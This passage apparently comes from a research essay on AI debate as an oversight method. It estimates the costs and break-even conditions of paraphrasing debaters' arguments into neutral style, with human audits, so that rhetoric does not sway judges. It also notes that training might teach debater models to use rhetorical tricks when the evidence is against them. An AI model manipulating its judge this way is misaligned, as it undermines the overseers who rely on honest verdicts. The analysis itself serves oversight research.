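| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.006 | $0.04 | $0.07 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.03 | $0.18 | $0.36 |

Anthropic's prices for reused input imply $2 per million tokens of new input for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $4 for Claude Opus 5.5. These are in the same range. The token counts are assumptions, and the cost depends most on the number of output tokens. If a model writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, a call to Astra costs about 17 cents instead of 3.

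Human review costs more than the model calls in most of these cases. At $18 an hour, a three-minute review of one flag costs 90 cents, so 0.81 flags per debate cost about 73 cents, roughly ten times as much as blind restatement with Sol. There is little reason to save on model calls, and restricting the round trip to flagged turns is worthwhile only because it reduces the number of false flags. The $18 rate is what Liu and colleagues paid ordinary readers, and a debate about a drug trial might need a reviewer who earns several times that.

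The reviews take about 2.4 minutes per debate, compared with the 15 minutes that Liu and colleagues expected each judge to need. Waiting for a reviewer may matter more than the review time itself. Independent model calls can run at the same time, and in Chejarla's tests three short answers took a median of 1.13 seconds, compared with 0.69 seconds for one. But 58% of debates would have at least one flagged turn and would have to wait for a person. Even with a perfect paraphraser, false alarms would hold up 47% of debates.

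Debaters' corrections can also return some rhetoric to the rewritten arguments. This effect has no price in money, so the break-even calculation has to count it as lost accuracy.

### Other ways to spend the budget

An audit with blind restatement on Sol and human review costs about 80 cents per debate. Moving the paraphraser from Sol to Astra would add only 14 cents, but to match the audit, the better paraphraser would have to cut the error rate from 5% to 1%. That may be too much to expect, since the best models in DELEGATE-52 still lost 3% to 6% of a document's content in one round trip. The overseer may also not trust the strongest model with this job. If a stronger model is trustworthy, it makes sense to upgrade the paraphraser first, because halving its error rate halves the spoiled verdicts with or without an audit.

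A stronger judge may be the better purchase if one is available. Judging takes a single call per debate, so an upgrade costs a few cents, and rewriting the arguments is unnecessary if style doesn't sway the judge. A stronger auditor may also be the better purchase, since restatement added almost nothing for the strongest model in Amster and colleagues' tests. Paying for one good model also seems wiser than paying for a panel. On one of Kohli's datasets, the best single model was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the majority vote of all nine. But debate is meant for cases where the trusted judge is weaker than the debaters, so a stronger judge will often be unavailable.

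The overseer could also pay for a critic. In the three pairings where debate helped in Elasky and colleagues' study, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge endorsed by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. Rebuttals made no measurable difference there, so the overseer might also drop the two rebuttals in Liu and colleagues' format, leaving four turns to rewrite. Dropping them would reduce spoiled verdicts from 3.0% to 2.0% without an audit, or from 0.6% to 0.4% with one, and cut every cost by a third. However, Elasky and colleagues used model judges, and human judges may benefit more from rebuttals.

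The overseer could also leave the arguments as they are and remind the judge to focus on physical evidence. Among Liu and colleagues' participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive. Better judges may be more inclined to look at evidence, so the gap doesn't show that a reminder would help. Still, a reminder costs almost nothing and can't distort an argument, so it is sensible to try one before rewriting.

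### The break-even condition

Rewriting is worthwhile if:

> G × (1 − r) > N × e × f × (1 − d) + W + K ÷ V

G is how much perfectly faithful rewriting would reduce wrong verdicts, and r is the share of that reduction lost when review reintroduces rhetoric. W is the share of verdicts that bad corrections make wrong. K is the cost of rewriting and auditing a debate, and V is the value of preventing one wrong verdict.

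With the numbers above, uncaught errors cost 0.6 points, bad corrections 0.3, and K is about 84 cents. If r is 10%, the gain from neutral style has to exceed:

- 1.1 percentage points if preventing a wrong verdict is worth $1,000
- 1.9 points if it is worth $100
- 10.3 points if it is worth $10

In the last case, human review costs more than it saves. That could well apply to training, where a system may need verdicts on millions of debates and each verdict matters little. Rewriting without an audit would then have to gain only about 3.4 points.

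For turns that the system rewrites anyway, the audit pays for itself if preventing a wrong verdict is worth more than about $38. If the paraphraser's error rate is 1% instead of 5%, the threshold rises to about $355.

The 8.6-point shift that Liu and colleagues measured is not a measure of G, because rhetorical tricks lower accuracy when the side with the wrong answer uses them and raise it when the other side does. If both sides use them equally often, removing the rhetoric leaves average accuracy about where it was.

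Suppose only the wrong side uses such tricks in 40% of debates, and only the right side in 20%. The net loss of accuracy is 20% of 8.6 points, or 1.7 points. If neutral style removes half of the effect, G is about 0.9 points, which is too little to justify rewriting even when a wrong verdict costs $1,000. If the proportions are instead 80% and 5%, G is about 3.2 points, and rewriting with an audit is worthwhile whether a wrong verdict costs $1,000 or $100. This could happen if training teaches debaters to resort to rhetoric when the evidence is against them.

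### The input that decides the answer

The next table varies one input at a time and leaves the others at their original values. The ranges are guesses about what is plausible.

| Input | Range | Wrong verdicts from uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per debate | 2 to 10 | 0.2% to 1.0% |
| Error rate (e) | 1% to 10% | 0.1% to 1.2% |
| Detection rate (d) | 95% to 50% | 0.2% to 1.5% |
| Chance that an error spoils the verdict (f) | 1% to 50% | 0.1% to 3.0% |

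Of these four, f matters most because it is the least certain. It could be 50% in a debate that depends on one dropout figure, or close to zero in one with several independent arguments on each side. An overseer can measure f with model judges by planting material errors in debates with known answers and counting how many verdicts change.

G has a wider range than any of them. It could be zero or negative, or it could approach 8.6 points if only the wrong side used rhetoric and rewriting in a neutral style removed all of it. If G is zero, no audit can make rewriting worthwhile, because an audit only limits the damage rewriting does. If G is 5 points, rewriting is better than leaving the arguments alone even without an audit, and adding one is worthwhile in debates where verdicts matter.

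To measure G, the overseer would run the same debates with original turns and with carefully verified rewrites, then compare the judges' accuracy. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 72% would require about 8,000 verdicts in each group. At the $4.50 per verdict that Liu and colleagues paid, human judges would cost about $72,000. Model judges would cost a few hundred dollars at most, but people and models respond to different kinds of rhetoric, so the result would only apply to model judges.
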